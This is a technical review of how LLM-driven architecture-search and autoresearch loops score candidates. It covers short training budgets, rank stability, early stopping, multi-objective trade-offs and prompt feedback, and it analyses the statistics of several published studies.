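Suppose a model has a loss of 3.2 nats per token and its tokens average 4.7 bytes. Its score is 3.2 / (0.693 × 4.7), or about 0.98. A second model has a lower loss, 2.7 nats per token, but its tokens average only 3.9 bytes. Its score is 2.7 / (0.693 × 3.9), or about 1.00, which is slightly worse.

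Loss per byte can be compared across models with different tokenizers. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The total loss therefore measures how well the model predicted the whole passage, however the tokenizer divided it, and the number of bytes is the same for every tokenizer.

However, both models must be scored on the same text. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, a set of course notes, describes an evaluation that covers a fixed number of tokens, which would span a different stretch of text under a different tokenizer. This problem doesn't arise within an autoresearch campaign because the tokenizer is in the locked file, so ranking candidates by bits per byte gives the same order as ranking them by loss per token.

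### One epoch, a fixed number of steps, or five minutes

With a one-epoch budget, every candidate trains on the same images. In batches of 128, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 give 391 updates, but the roughly 9,500 of ImageNette give only about 74. If batch size can differ between candidates, the number of updates can too, since batches of 32 give four times as many as batches of 128.

A one-epoch budget favours networks that learn quickly at the start, and it does not penalise heavy computation per image. It also hides the value of some good techniques. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, helps mainly by preventing a network from memorising its examples. A network that has seen each image only once has had little chance to do this, so dropout usually looks harmful after one epoch even if it would help after fifty.

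A fixed number of steps also doesn't account for how long each step takes. If the architecture can change, this favours large models, which tend to learn more per step and aren't penalised for being slow. A step budget makes more sense when the architecture is fixed. Prime Intellect, an AI company, used a related measure, the number of steps needed to reach a target validation loss, and let its agents change only the optimiser, the schedules, the initialisation and some hyperparameters. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, the record was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human baseline of 2,990.

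Under a five-minute training limit, candidates with slower steps complete fewer of them. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) states as a proposition that, on identical hardware, the order of candidates under this limit reflects "a genuine capability difference" and not unequal numbers of steps. This claim is too strong, because the number of steps a design completes in the time affects its score, and the best design for five minutes may not be the best for five hours.

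A large autoresearch run illustrates this. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, gave a coding agent 16 graphics cards for eight hours. Models with ten or more layers either crashed or completed too few steps to match the eight-layer starting model. Halving the batch size helped because it allowed more steps. The best width was 768 values per layer, which allowed about 1,060 steps, compared with 1,450 for a narrower model. The next wider model the agent tried was too slow to benefit from its extra capacity. This limit therefore favors small and medium-sized models and operations that run efficiently on the particular card.

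The choice of GPU can affect a candidate's score more than the changes being tested. SkyPilot's agent used both H100s and the faster H200s. The same code scored about 0.005 bits per byte better on the H200, while the largest single improvement late in the search was about 0.001. A loop that compared scores across the two GPUs could easily have kept a worse candidate because it ran on the H200.

Some rankings also depended on the GPU. On the H100, lowering the learning rate to 3% of its starting value sometimes beat lowering it to 5%, but it consistently lost on the H200. SkyPilot attributes this to the H200's extra training steps, but the H100 results were inconsistent, so variation between random seeds may explain part of the difference. The agent eventually screened ideas on the H100s and reran the best two or three on the H200s, so at least the finalists were compared on the same hardware.

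### Whether the early order lasts

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. For n candidates without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. The value is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose five candidates rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 after one epoch and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 after full training. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 0.8. That sounds high, but the early winner is not the final winner, and a keep-if-better loop would have built on the wrong network.

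Gu and colleagues left fully retraining their best networks to future work. Their DeepSeek campaign on CIFAR-10 trained 1,519 networks for one epoch each, so training the top three for 50 epochs would have added only about 10% to the total number of training epochs. Without such a test, their campaigns show that a frozen language model can raise one-epoch accuracy, but not that it can find networks that perform better when fully trained.

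They defend the one-epoch score by comparing it with training-free scores, which require only an untrained network. One such score measures how differently the network's units respond to a batch of images. Others are based on the gradients at the start of training. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026), another paper on generating networks with language models, makes the same argument. Both papers cite rank correlations of roughly 0.50 to 0.82 between the strongest training-free scores and final accuracy on standard benchmarks. Even a correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variance unexplained, since 0.82 squared is 0.67.

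But neither paper measures a correlation for one-epoch accuracy on the same networks, so the weakness of training-free scores doesn't show that one-epoch accuracy is reliable. The benchmarks also contain only small networks assembled from a fixed list of parts, so the correlations of 0.50 to 0.82 may not carry over to generated code, which isn't limited to such a list.

Adhikari and colleagues ran the missing test in 2026. They took the 20 best edited networks from each of three small generators, ranked by one-epoch accuracy, and trained them for 50 epochs. For the generator Mistral, the rank correlation was 0.926, and their abstract concludes that one-epoch accuracy "reliably preserves performance rankings". The results for the other two are less encouraging, as Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search*, report:

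| Generator | Networks compared | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 0.926 | below 0.000001 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15 | 0.635 | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 12 | 0.495 | 0.102 |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two orders were unrelated. DeepSeek's result could easily be chance.

Another problem with the Mistral figure is that it mixes datasets, so the ranking partly reflects how difficult each dataset is. Of the top 20 networks, 45% were trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 50% on CelebA (classifying faces) and 5% on SVHN (photographed house numbers). Suppose that 8 of the networks were trained on MNIST and 8 on CelebA, and that every MNIST network scored higher than every CelebA network after both 1 and 50 epochs. Even if the first epoch gave no information about the order within either dataset, the expected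 rank correlation would be 0.75. Reaching 0.926 would then take a correlation of about 0.7 within each dataset, which is still useful but much less impressive.

Choosing the top 20 networks by raw accuracy across six datasets favoured the easiest datasets. All of DeepSeek's selected networks were trained on MNIST, as were most of Qwen's. Nearly every good network scores close to 99% on MNIST, so their order is hard to predict with any short test. The study also gives almost no information about CIFAR-10, the dataset for which these systems report their main results. Choosing the top 20 within each dataset would have made a better test.

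The second paper offers a theory of when the order should last. It divides the variance of the fully trained accuracies by the variance of the change between brief and full training, and calls the result the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR. If both quantities follow normal distributions and the change is random, the expected rank correlation is

$$\rho_S=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{1+1/\text{SNR}}}\right)$$

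An SNR of 1 gives about 0.69. In general, a short test can distinguish networks that differ greatly but not ones that are nearly equal.

The formula fits the data badly. For Mistral, whose SNR was 0.33, it predicts 0.48, but the actual value was 0.93. For Qwen, whose SNR was 0.011, it predicts 0.10, but the actual value was 0.64. A likely reason is that the formula counts systematic changes in accuracy as noise. Mistral's reported figures imply that accuracies were more than twice as spread out after one epoch as after fifty, so the weaker networks mostly caught up. This narrows the gaps between networks without necessarily changing their order.

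### What early discarding shows

The strongest support for one-epoch tests comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024), which both Gu and colleagues and *From Memorization to Creativity* cite. Egele and colleagues trained 200 random configurations of a network for one epoch each, then trained the best three for 100 epochs each and returned the best of those. This takes 500 epochs, compared with 20,000 for training all 200 fully. Across 17 datasets, the final result was often about as good as with full training, but on several it was worse by a statistically significant margin.

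The early ranking does not have to be accurate for this to work. Egele and colleagues explain the result with learning curves, which show that some of the best final networks were also among the best after one epoch. The method can therefore discard every network that learns slowly at first and still do well, if one that learns quickly ends up equally good.

Three differences limit how far this result applies to language-model loops. First, Egele and colleagues tested only fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, whereas the loops usually produce convolutional networks. Second, their random configurations varied enormously, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 10 in the classification experiments. On three datasets, about 80% of the networks did worse than always guessing the most common class, and one epoch is more than enough to identify those.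 Late in a campaign, a generator mostly produces variations on a good incumbent, which are much harder to tell apart. Third, Egele and colleagues trained three finalists fully before choosing, whereas under keep-if-better every choice is based on the short test.

Experiments in other fields suggest that the best design and the best recipe can both depend on the budget. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) studies networks that predict physical simulations. Raising the time limit from 12 to 36 hours on one task changed which configuration the search selected, because larger models and slower schedules had enough time to do well. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) found something similar for language models that apply the same layers repeatedly. When the budget was longer, the best setup changed from sending the training signal back through fewer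 repetitions with a learning rate of 0.016 to sending it back through more repetitions with a rate of 0.008.

In other cases, the order holds. *Does Transolver really need a Transformer?* (2026) compares simplified versions of a network that predicts airflow around cars. After 10,000 steps, the simplest version already had 1.52 times the original's error on the car's surface, and by 50,000 steps the ratio had grown to 1.62. A version with only the attention between tokens removed stayed between 0.996 and 1.009 times the original's error, so neither of those two was consistently better.

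In Karpathy's run, 20 changes found in five-minute tests sped up the training of a larger model by 11%, which is also encouraging. But Fortune describes a test of all 20 changes together, so some of them could have been useless or harmful on the larger model even though the combination helped.

These results support using one epoch to remove hopeless candidates, but not to choose between candidates a point or two apart. A reasonable evaluator would filter candidates with the short run and periodically train a few of the best for much longer.

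### Predicting the final score and stopping early

A loop can also try to predict the result of full training. NNGPT does this with a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, which Kochnev and colleagues fine-tuned on more than 1,200 recorded runs. The prompt contains the network's code, the preprocessing and metric code, the hyperparameters, the planned number of epochs, and the validation accuracy after epochs 1 and 2. The model predicts the network's best accuracy and the epoch at which it will occur. The researchers split the data by task, dataset and architecture to prevent the model from recognising near-copies of its training examples.

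The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.145, or 14.5 percentage points, and the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.78. As with Mistral's networks, the overall figure mixes datasets:

| Dataset | Typical error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.033 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.159 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.167 | −0.03 |
| ImageNette | 0.244 | 0.50 |
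| COCO | 0.149 | 0.82 |
| All eight datasets | 0.145 | 0.78 |

A predictor can get a high overall correlation largely by learning that MNIST networks score high and CIFAR-100 networks score low. But a loop needs to compare networks on the same dataset, and on CIFAR-100 the predictions were no help. On CIFAR-10, an error of 16 points is too large to choose between good candidates. A useful baseline for this predictor would be the accuracy after epoch 2 alone, which requires no language model.

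NNGPT uses the predictions to stop runs that seem likely to end badly and to decide which runs go first. Kochnev and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates to make this safer. That matters because stopping a good run can lose the best network of the campaign without anyone noticing, while continuing a bad one wastes a known amount of time.

Other methods use only the learning curve. Every 30 seconds, the system of Jain and colleagues fits a curve to the loss so far, extrapolates it to the end of the run and compares the result with a threshold:

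$$\hat L(t)=a\,t^{-b}+c,\qquad \text{threshold}=\text{best score so far}+\alpha\sigma$$

σ is the standard deviation of earlier final scores, and α sets the tolerance. Suppose the fit gives a = 1.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.90, with the loss converted to bits per byte. The predicted score at 300 seconds is then 1.05. If the best score is 0.98, σ is 0.03 and α is 1, the threshold is 1.01. The predicted score is above the threshold, so the system stops the run if it is confident enough in the prediction.

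If a share p of the runs stop after a fraction μ of their full training time, the loop can do 1 / (1 − p(1 − μ)) times as many runs in the same total time. For example, stopping half of the runs at 40% of their training time allows 1.43 times as many.

Such a curve can give a wrong prediction when the learning rate changes during the run. Ferreira and colleagues list the settings of autoresearch's starting script, in which the learning rate falls to zero over the second half of training. Loss often drops faster then, so a curve fitted to the first half tends to predict a worse score than the candidate would reach. The error is largest for candidates that use a high learning rate early and improve late.

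Egele and colleagues compared two such extrapolation methods with simpler rules. One saved almost no training on most datasets. The other used about a tenth of the epochs of full training, but raising its stopping threshold from 50% to 95% confidence barely changed its behaviour, which suggests that its predictions were overconfident. They also tested successive halving, which keeps training a network only if it ranks in, say, the top half of earlier networks at the same epoch. None of the three was much better than training every network for the same small number of epochs and then finishing the best few, so a new loop should probably start with that simpler method.

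### One recipe for every network

Training every candidate with the same optimiser and learning rate can favour some networks over others. *Towards Robust Training in NNGPT AutoML Pipeline* (Abramochkin, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026) studied this by training 33 networks from LEMUR with all 18 pairings of three loss functions and six optimisers. Each of the resulting 594 variants trained for five epochs with a learning rate of 0.01.

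Cross-entropy with Adam or AdamW, two optimisers that adjust the step size separately for each weight, gave the highest average accuracy. SGD with momentum did well on standard convolutional classifiers but was less reliable across the whole collection. Adagrad and Adadelta, two older adaptive methods, did worst. NGL, a newer loss function discovered by a genetic algorithm, came close to cross-entropy when used with Adam but failed badly with SGD.

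Abramochkin and colleagues conclude that no pair is best for every network. That doesn't settle whether a fixed recipe ranks networks fairly, because average scores don't show whether the order changes between recipes. Suppose networks A and B score 62% and 60% with SGD. With Adam, they might score 69% and 67%, or 66% and 70%. The average rises from 61% to 68% in both cases, but only the second reverses the order. Ranking the 33 networks under each recipe and calculating the rank correlation between the lists would answer the question, and the 594 results already contain the data for this.

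The design also makes some recipes look worse than they are. Optimisers need different learning rates, but the design used 0.01 for all of them, which Abramochkin and colleagues blame for the poor results of Adagrad and Adadelta. One of the three losses, negative log-likelihood, expects log-probabilities, but many of the networks output raw scores, so its results are partly due to a mismatch in the code. Completion rates also varied, from 100% on three datasets to 10.3% on MNIST, so averages for different datasets cover different sets of networks.

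Even so, the results give reason to doubt loops that, like Gu and colleagues', use only SGD with a learning rate of 0.01. Such a loop probably favours ordinary convolutional networks over designs that need an adaptive optimiser, and the generator would learn from the scores to avoid those designs. Training each candidate under two recipes and keeping the better score would reduce this bias but double the training compute. Letting the generator write a recipe for each candidate also avoids the bias, but then a gain may come from a better learning rate instead of a better network.

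### Combining several measures

Accuracy is rarely the only goal. A network for a phone must also be small and fast, and the evaluator needs a rule for trading these off. The simplest is a weighted sum. The table scores five invented candidates by accuracy minus w times the number of parameters in millions:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Parameters | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
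| A | 72% | 10 million | **71.0** | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| B | 70% | 4 million | 69.6 | **68.0** | 62.0 |
| C | 66% | 1 million | 65.9 | 65.5 | **64.0** |
| D | 69% | 6 million | 68.4 | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| E | 67% | 3 million | 66.7 | 65.5 | 61.0 |

Each weight gives a different winner. At w = 0.5, an extra million parameters lowers the score as much as losing half a percentage point of accuracy. A and B tie at w = 0.33, and B and C tie at w = 1.33, so a small change in w near either value is enough to change the winner. Jain and colleagues use such a sum as the reward for their agent, adding a weighted bonus for efficiency to the improvement in bits per byte. (Their printed formula subtracts the improvement, which is evidently a mistake.) A composite score also gives a generator more ways to raise its score without designing a better network.

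A Pareto front removes the need to choose a weight. It contains every candidate except those for which another candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. D is not on the front, because B is both more accurate and smaller. The other four are. No weight makes E the winner of a weighted sum of this form, but E is the best choice for someone whose limit is exactly three million parameters. A front can contain several candidates, so keep-if-better needs another rule to pick an incumbent from it. A candidate can also end up on the front by luck if its advantage is smaller than the variation between random seeds.

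Egele and colleagues used Pareto fronts to compare stopping rules by final error and total epochs. They measured how much of the range of observed trade-offs each rule covered. Training for a constant number of epochs covered the most on 16 of the 17 datasets.

A loop can set a hard limit on one measure and optimise another. B wins if the limit is five million parameters, and C wins if it is two million. Some limits concern the hardware, such as the 80-gigabyte cap on training memory in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments.

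*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) set a limit on quality instead and searched for the smallest language model that scored below 2.0 bits per byte. It divided 20 GPU-hours in four ways:

| Training time per candidate | Candidates | Parameters of the best model | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60 | 123,272 | 1.99 |
| 40 minutes | 30 | 3,194,960 | 1.20 |
| 80 minutes | 15 | 11,542,672 | 1.06 |
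| 100 minutes | 12 | 7,864,464 | 1.15 |

The search with the shortest runs found by far the smallest model and was the only one to come close to the limit. The others ended with models much better than the task required, probably because they had too few attempts to keep shrinking them. Each setting ran only once, with the same random seed, so the table doesn't establish the best way to divide a budget. The ranking also depends strongly on the goal. If the objective had been the lowest bits per byte, the 80-minute runs would have come first and the 20-minute runs last.

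## How results are written back into the prompt

Unless a loop also fine-tunes its generator, the generator's only information about earlier candidates is what the next prompt contains. The loop's designer has to choose which networks, scores, errors and advice to include. Published systems differ widely in what they include, and few papers test whether the information improves the search.

### The first prompt

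Before there are any results, the prompt can contain only the task, the required interface, some limits and networks from elsewhere. Duvvuri and colleagues print the full template they used with NNGPT. It starts with an instruction to write an improved network that combines the best elements of the networks shown, then gives the complete code of one main network and one to six supporting networks, each with its accuracy. The rules at the end require the generator to keep LEMUR's interface, including the class name `Net` and its methods, and to return the whole file. The network may use only standard PyTorch, must list a learning rate and a momentum as its hyperparameters, and must fit the image size and number of classes.

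The experiment varied the number of supporting networks. The program drew them at random from LEMUR's best entries for the dataset, so that longer prompts would not also have better examples. The generator was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder model fine-tuned on LEMUR. Each accepted network trained for one epoch.

| Supporting examples | Networks counted | Mean accuracy, six datasets weighted equally |
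|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,394 | 51.5% |
| 2 | 306 | 49.8% |
| 3 | 103 | 53.1% |
| 4 | 102 | 47.3% |
| 5 | 121 | 43.0% |
| 6 | 7 | too few to compare |

The "success rates" that Kochnev and colleagues list beside these counts are only ratios to the one-example count, according to the note under their table. The 99.8% failure rate discussed earlier is also relative to that count.

It is unclear what the figure 3,394 counts. Duvvuri and colleagues call it "total queries" when calculating the failure rate for six examples, but they also include it in a total of 4,033 generated architectures. Elsewhere they report 1,268 unique networks for the one-example prompt. If 3,394 was the number of one-example queries, only 37% of them produced a new network. The counts for three, four and five examples are also nearly equal, which looks more like the result of a target of about 100 networks per setting than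 of a falling success rate.

The collapse at six examples may still be real. Both papers attribute it to overfilling the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. At roughly 500 tokens per network, seven networks take up 3,500 tokens before the generator has written anything. That would nearly fill a 4,000-token window but is very little for the large models of 2026, so the limit of six is probably specific to this generator.

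The evidence that three examples are best is also weak. The whole advantage comes from CIFAR-100, where mean accuracy rose from 14.5% with one example to 26.1% with three. On the other five datasets together, the mean was 58.9% with one example and 58.5% with three. The CIFAR-100 difference (p = 0.001) remains significant after correction for the experiment's 24 comparisons, but most of the other differences reported as significant do not.

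The number of examples in the prompt seemed to change the kind of network generated. Duvvuri and colleagues report that the networks they examined from one-example prompts were close variations on AlexNet. With three examples, the generator sometimes joined residual blocks, which add a block's input to its output, to an AlexNet-style classifier. This makes sense, since a generator given one design has little to combine it with.

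### Forms of feedback

The simplest feedback is a sorted list of past solutions with their scores, as in OPRO. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) lists OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve as newer systems that put past programs and scores in the generator's prompt. Such a list is compact and needs no other model to interpret it, but the generator must infer why one program scored better than another.

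It can be hard to tell from a score which edits helped. Suppose a candidate adds a block, doubles the batch size and removes dropout, and its accuracy rises by 2 points. The block may have added 4 points and the larger batches taken away 2, but the total doesn't show this. *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026) argues formally that a finite list of scores cannot determine the right edit. Its system, HERO, therefore hides the scores from the generator, asks for several small edits that don't overlap, and recombines a selection of them. However, the argument relies on no assumptions about how programs relate to scores. A language model already has some information about which edits usually help, so a few scores might still be enough to improve its choice of edits.

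EvoPrompting includes good code in the generator's prompt and sets a slightly higher target score. The code gives the generator a working starting point, while the target, such as 72%, mainly provides a direction without specifying how to reach it.

Error text is the most specific feedback available after a crash, but a network that trains normally and performs poorly produces none, so some systems have a language model write a diagnosis. The prompt in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) contains the current program, its performance metrics, written feedback, recommendations that another model has drawn from earlier programs, and an instruction to make targeted improvements instead of rewriting everything. A diagnosis can be much more informative than a score, but it is a guess that the evaluator doesn't check.

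All of these can disappear from the prompt as new results arrive, but a lasting file of lessons remains. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta's research agents use to develop recommendation models, where a single training run can take days. Each model has a "playbook", a text file that the agent reads at the start of every session. It records the important files, naming rules, the validation command, the settings for submitting a job, procedures that have worked, and dead ends. Each dead end is written as a "DO NOT" instruction that gives the error, its cause and its remedy. A separate log records whether each research idea had a positive, neutral or negative result.

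The researchers followed 31 iterations on one model and counted the steps the agent spent recovering from operational failures, such as a wrong hardware setting or mismatched software versions. The average fell from 4.0 recovery steps per iteration at the start to 1.3 in iterations 5 to 20. After the team changed the baseline model, each of the next five iterations needed recovery steps. The average over the last six was 0.5, and all of those steps occurred in one iteration.

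Errors returned after the baseline changed and disappeared once the playbook had new entries, which suggests that the playbook helped. But there was no comparison run without it, and engineers might have fixed some of the underlying problems in the meantime. The count also excludes debugging of the model code, so it measures whether jobs run smoothly, not whether the agent designs better models. Lessons about design can also stop applying when the baseline changes. Six changes that had helped the old baseline failed on the new one, apparently because the new model already captured the same information.

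Li and colleagues also found that the agent seldom consulted numerical scores in its records and mostly followed the written instructions. For a rule such as "this graphics card fails with this model", a sentence is more useful than a number, but the same may not be true when a generator has to choose between two network designs.

### The loop of Gu and colleagues

Gu and colleagues combine the incumbent's code, error text and a written diagnosis. The same frozen language model writes the networks, as the Code Generator, and diagnoses the results, as the Prompt Improver. Each iteration goes as follows:

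1. The Code Generator receives a role description, the task, the incumbent's code and the latest suggestions. It returns a complete network.
2. The evaluator checks and trains the network. The outcome is an accuracy or an error message.
3. Keep-if-better decides whether the new network becomes the incumbent.
4. The loop adds the attempt to the feedback memory and deletes the oldest entry if there are more than five.
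5. The Prompt Improver receives the incumbent and its accuracy, the latest code and its outcome, and the memory. It returns a reason for the result, an "inspiration" from another discipline, and concrete suggestions for the next iteration.

Each memory entry records the problem the Prompt Improver identified, the change it suggested, and the outcome. The researchers call the design Markovian, meaning that the next suggestion depends only on the incumbent and the recent attempts. The main practical benefit is that the prompt doesn't keep growing over 2,000 iterations.

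Here is an invented prompt to the Prompt Improver after a crash. The incumbent has three blocks, and the latest candidate was meant to add the third block's input to its output.

```
Best network so far: accuracy 61.3%
[code: three blocks with 32, 64 and 128 channels]

Latest network: failed
[code: as above, with block 3's input added to its output]
Error: The size of tensor a (4) must match the size of
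tensor b (8) at non-singleton dimension 3

Last five attempts (problem / suggestion / outcome)
37  overfitting / dropout of 0.5 / 52.7%
38  unstable activations / batch normalisation / 61.3%, new best
39  weak classifier / hidden layer of 512 units / 59.8%
40  too few filters / 256 channels in block 3 / 60.9%
41  fading gradients / add input of block 3 to output / error

Explain the result and suggest the next change.
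```

The third block halves the image, so its output is 4 by 4 and its input 8 by 8. It also doubles the number of channels, which the error doesn't mention because PyTorch stops at the first mismatch. A good suggestion fixes both by passing the input through a 1 by 1 convolution with 128 filters and a step of two. Suppose the Code Generator does this and accuracy rises to 63.0%. The next prompt is then:

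```
Best network so far: accuracy 63.0% (previous best 61.3%)
[code: three blocks, with a convolution on the shortcut]

Latest network: the same as the best network

Last five attempts (problem / suggestion / outcome)
38  unstable activations / batch normalisation / 61.3%, new best
39  weak classifier / hidden layer of 512 units / 59.8%
40  too few filters / 256 channels in block 3 / 60.9%
41  fading gradients / add input of block 3 to output / error
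42  shortcut has wrong shape / 1x1 convolution / 63.0%, new best

Explain the result and suggest the next change.
```

Attempt 37 is no longer in the prompt, so nothing there discourages the Prompt Improver from suggesting dropout again. That entry's diagnosis of overfitting was also doubtful, since overfitting is unlikely after one epoch. Gu and colleagues say that this format lets the model learn causal patterns between design decisions and outcomes. But the evaluator measures only the outcome, and the supposed cause is just what the Prompt Improver wrote.

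### What the gains show

All three generators found much better networks on CIFAR-10 than their first valid one:

| Generator | Valid networks | First accuracy | Best accuracy | Rank correlation of accuracy with iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1,519 | 28.2% | 69.2% | 0.754 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 376 | 50.0% | 71.5% | 0.561 |
| GLM-5 | 91 | 43.2% | 62.0% | 0.422 |

Gu and colleagues use the first network's accuracy as their baseline because it shows what the generator can do without feedback. But the baseline is a single attempt, while the final result is the best of up to 2,000, so even a generator that was never given a score would usually beat its first network. The gain also depends heavily on that first attempt. DeepSeek has by far the largest gain, 41 points, mainly because its first network was so poor. If that network had reached 50%, as Qwen's did, the gain would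 have been 19 points.

The fair comparison is with the best of an equal number of networks that the same generator writes without feedback. Other results from the same laboratory suggest that this could be a strong baseline. The one-example networks of Duvvuri and colleagues averaged 38.7% on CIFAR-10 after one epoch, and a published effect size implies a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the accuracies roughly follow a normal distribution, about 2% of such networks, or about seven in 376, would beat Qwen's record of 71.5%. This is only a rough estimate of what luck could achieve over many draws, because their generator was fine-tuned and had strong networks in its prompt, and the accuracies may not be normally distributed.

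The upward trends are better evidence for the loop. Independent draws would be no better at the end of a campaign than at the start, but DeepSeek's later networks were clearly better than its early ones, so something in the loop must have raised their quality. It may not have been the feedback memory. The prompt also contains the incumbent's code, and a small edit to a good network usually gives another fairly good network, even without any understanding of why the original was good.

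The trend is also missing in some campaigns. Qwen's correlation on CIFAR-100 was 0.037 over 1,064 networks, which is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.2), although the paper describes every correlation as significant. Qwen's best accuracy there rose only from 27.0% to 29.6%, which repeated sampling could easily explain.

To separate the effects of the prompt's parts, Gu and colleagues ran DeepSeek without the feedback memory and without the incumbent's code. They report that the search then stagnated or got worse, and never surpassed the full loop's first network. Their own description contradicts the second claim, because the run without feedback on CIFAR-10 reached about 66%, far above the first network's 28.2% and only 3 points below the full loop's best. They call this an incidental discovery that was "swiftly lost without history retention".

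The 66% network was lost only from the prompt, and saving one file would have kept it. The full loop is judged by the best network it ever found, so the run without feedback should be too. On that measure, the memory added about 3 points, which could be luck because the runs weren't repeated. One 66% network doesn't prove that sampling without feedback works reliably, but it does show that DeepSeek could write a network nearly as good as the loop's best without the memory. The memory may have improved the typical candidate more than the best one, which is the only one a search needs.

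### A comparison with equal budgets

*Curating Same-Family Neural Networks for LLM-Guided Model Improvement* (Baghel, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026) avoids this problem by giving both sides of its comparison 64 attempts each. Its system, TuneNNGen, tries to improve a weak network from LEMUR, called the target. In one route, the prompt contains only the target. In the other, it also contains one better network of the same family, called the source, and the source's training settings and accuracy. In each route, half the attempts change the training settings and half edit the architecture.

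This tests the value of an example and not of repeated feedback, since no attempt learns from the ones before it. The target on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 12.5%. The researchers tried two sources, one at 74.3% with the same arrangement of layers as the target and one at 81.9% with a different design. The table gives the best one-epoch accuracy without and with the source:

| Generator | CIFAR-10, similar source | CIFAR-10, more accurate source | SVHN |
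|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.0% → 50.5% | 23.5% → 42.1% | 22.5% → 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.6% → 47.6% | 23.9% → 48.1% | 19.6% → 19.6% |
| OlympicCoder-7B | 49.7% → 48.1% | 48.8% → 40.3% | 20.9% → 19.7% |

The source helped in five of the nine cases, tied in one and hurt in three. The tie, at 19.6% on SVHN, is uninformative because a network gets that score by always guessing the most common digit. The three cases where the source hurt all involved OlympicCoder, which found good settings on CIFAR-10 without help. The similar source had a more favourable effect than the more accurate one for all three generators, but one target and two sources are too few to establish a general rule.

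Repeating the DeepSeek experiment with the similar source gave advantages of 26.5, 26.8 and 28.0 points. Two independent runs of the target-only route differed by at most 2.3 points, so sampling luck doesn't explain the result. Baghel and colleagues then trained the best recipes from the third run for five epochs with three random seeds and scored them on images set aside from the training data. The guided recipe averaged 76.5% and the target-only recipe 35.6%.

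The two recipes used the same architecture, learning rate and momentum. The main difference was the batch size, 64 in the guided recipe and 512 in the other, which means 704 updates per epoch compared with 88. The source may have helped mostly by showing the generator a sensible batch size. (Dropout was also slightly lower, and the researchers didn't test either change alone.)

Other recipes held up less well. On SVHN, the guided recipe's lead shrank from 57 points after one epoch to 0.3 points after five, as the target-only recipe caught up. In one CIFAR-10 comparison with OlympicCoder, the guided recipe reached only 38.9% after five epochs, while the target-only recipe reached 79.9%.

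Equal numbers of attempts also don't guarantee equal numbers of distinct recipes. In the third DeepSeek run, 121 of the 128 attempts gave a score, but the target-only route produced only one distinct recipe and the guided route produced four. The source may have helped partly by making the generator repeat itself less. A higher sampling temperature, which makes a language model's choices more random, might have reduced the repetition without a source.

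A control that copies the source's training settings to the target unchanged shows how much of the gain required a language model. On CIFAR-10 with the similar source, copying gave 42.7%, compared with 24.0% for the best target-only candidate and 50.5% for the best guided one, so copying accounts for 18.7 of the 26.5 points gained. On SVHN, copying achieved nothing because the source's learning rate was far too low for the target to learn much in one epoch, while the generator's adapted settings reached 78.8%. The comparison slightly favours the generator, since copying yields one candidate and the guided figure is the best of many.

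The most revealing control varied the quality of the source network. If the generator were responding to that quality, a worse source should have led to different proposals, but 22 of 24 outputs were identical whatever the source's quality. Baghel and colleagues warn that other features of the prompt could have influenced this test, but the result suggests that these small generators mostly borrowed from the source regardless of how well it had performed.

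### Whether generators use the scores

Giving the generator false scores tests this directly. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, did so with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model. It chose 12 settings for fine-tuning a network that predicts how a physical quantity changes over time. Each run had 20 trials, and the model received the settings and validation errors from earlier trials.

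The researchers rebuilt the prompt from particular points in finished runs, shuffled the errors among the settings already tried, and asked the model for the next proposal again. As a control, they kept every error in its place and only changed the notation, for example from 0.0129 to 1.29e-2. Shuffling moved the proposal by about as much as changing one categorical setting, such as the loss function, and the effect was positive in all 18 runs. The change in notation had no measurable effect, although it altered more characters in the prompt. So the model responded to which settings had received which errors.

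Chan and Mora Jimenez did not test whether the model's response was useful, because they never continued the search from the shuffled prompts to compare the final results. The model beat random search in all 36 runs, but its first proposal, made before it received any scores, was typically better than 92% of the random configurations. Much of its success may therefore have come from what it had already learned about training networks.

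Experiments in other fields have compared final results, and most found that accurate feedback helped little. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compares real feedback with a placebo that keeps the history and a rough signal of progress but omits the details of what each test achieved. The share of planted bugs that the tests caught was 0.13 percentage points higher with real feedback for one model and 0.50 points lower for another, and both confidence intervals include zero.

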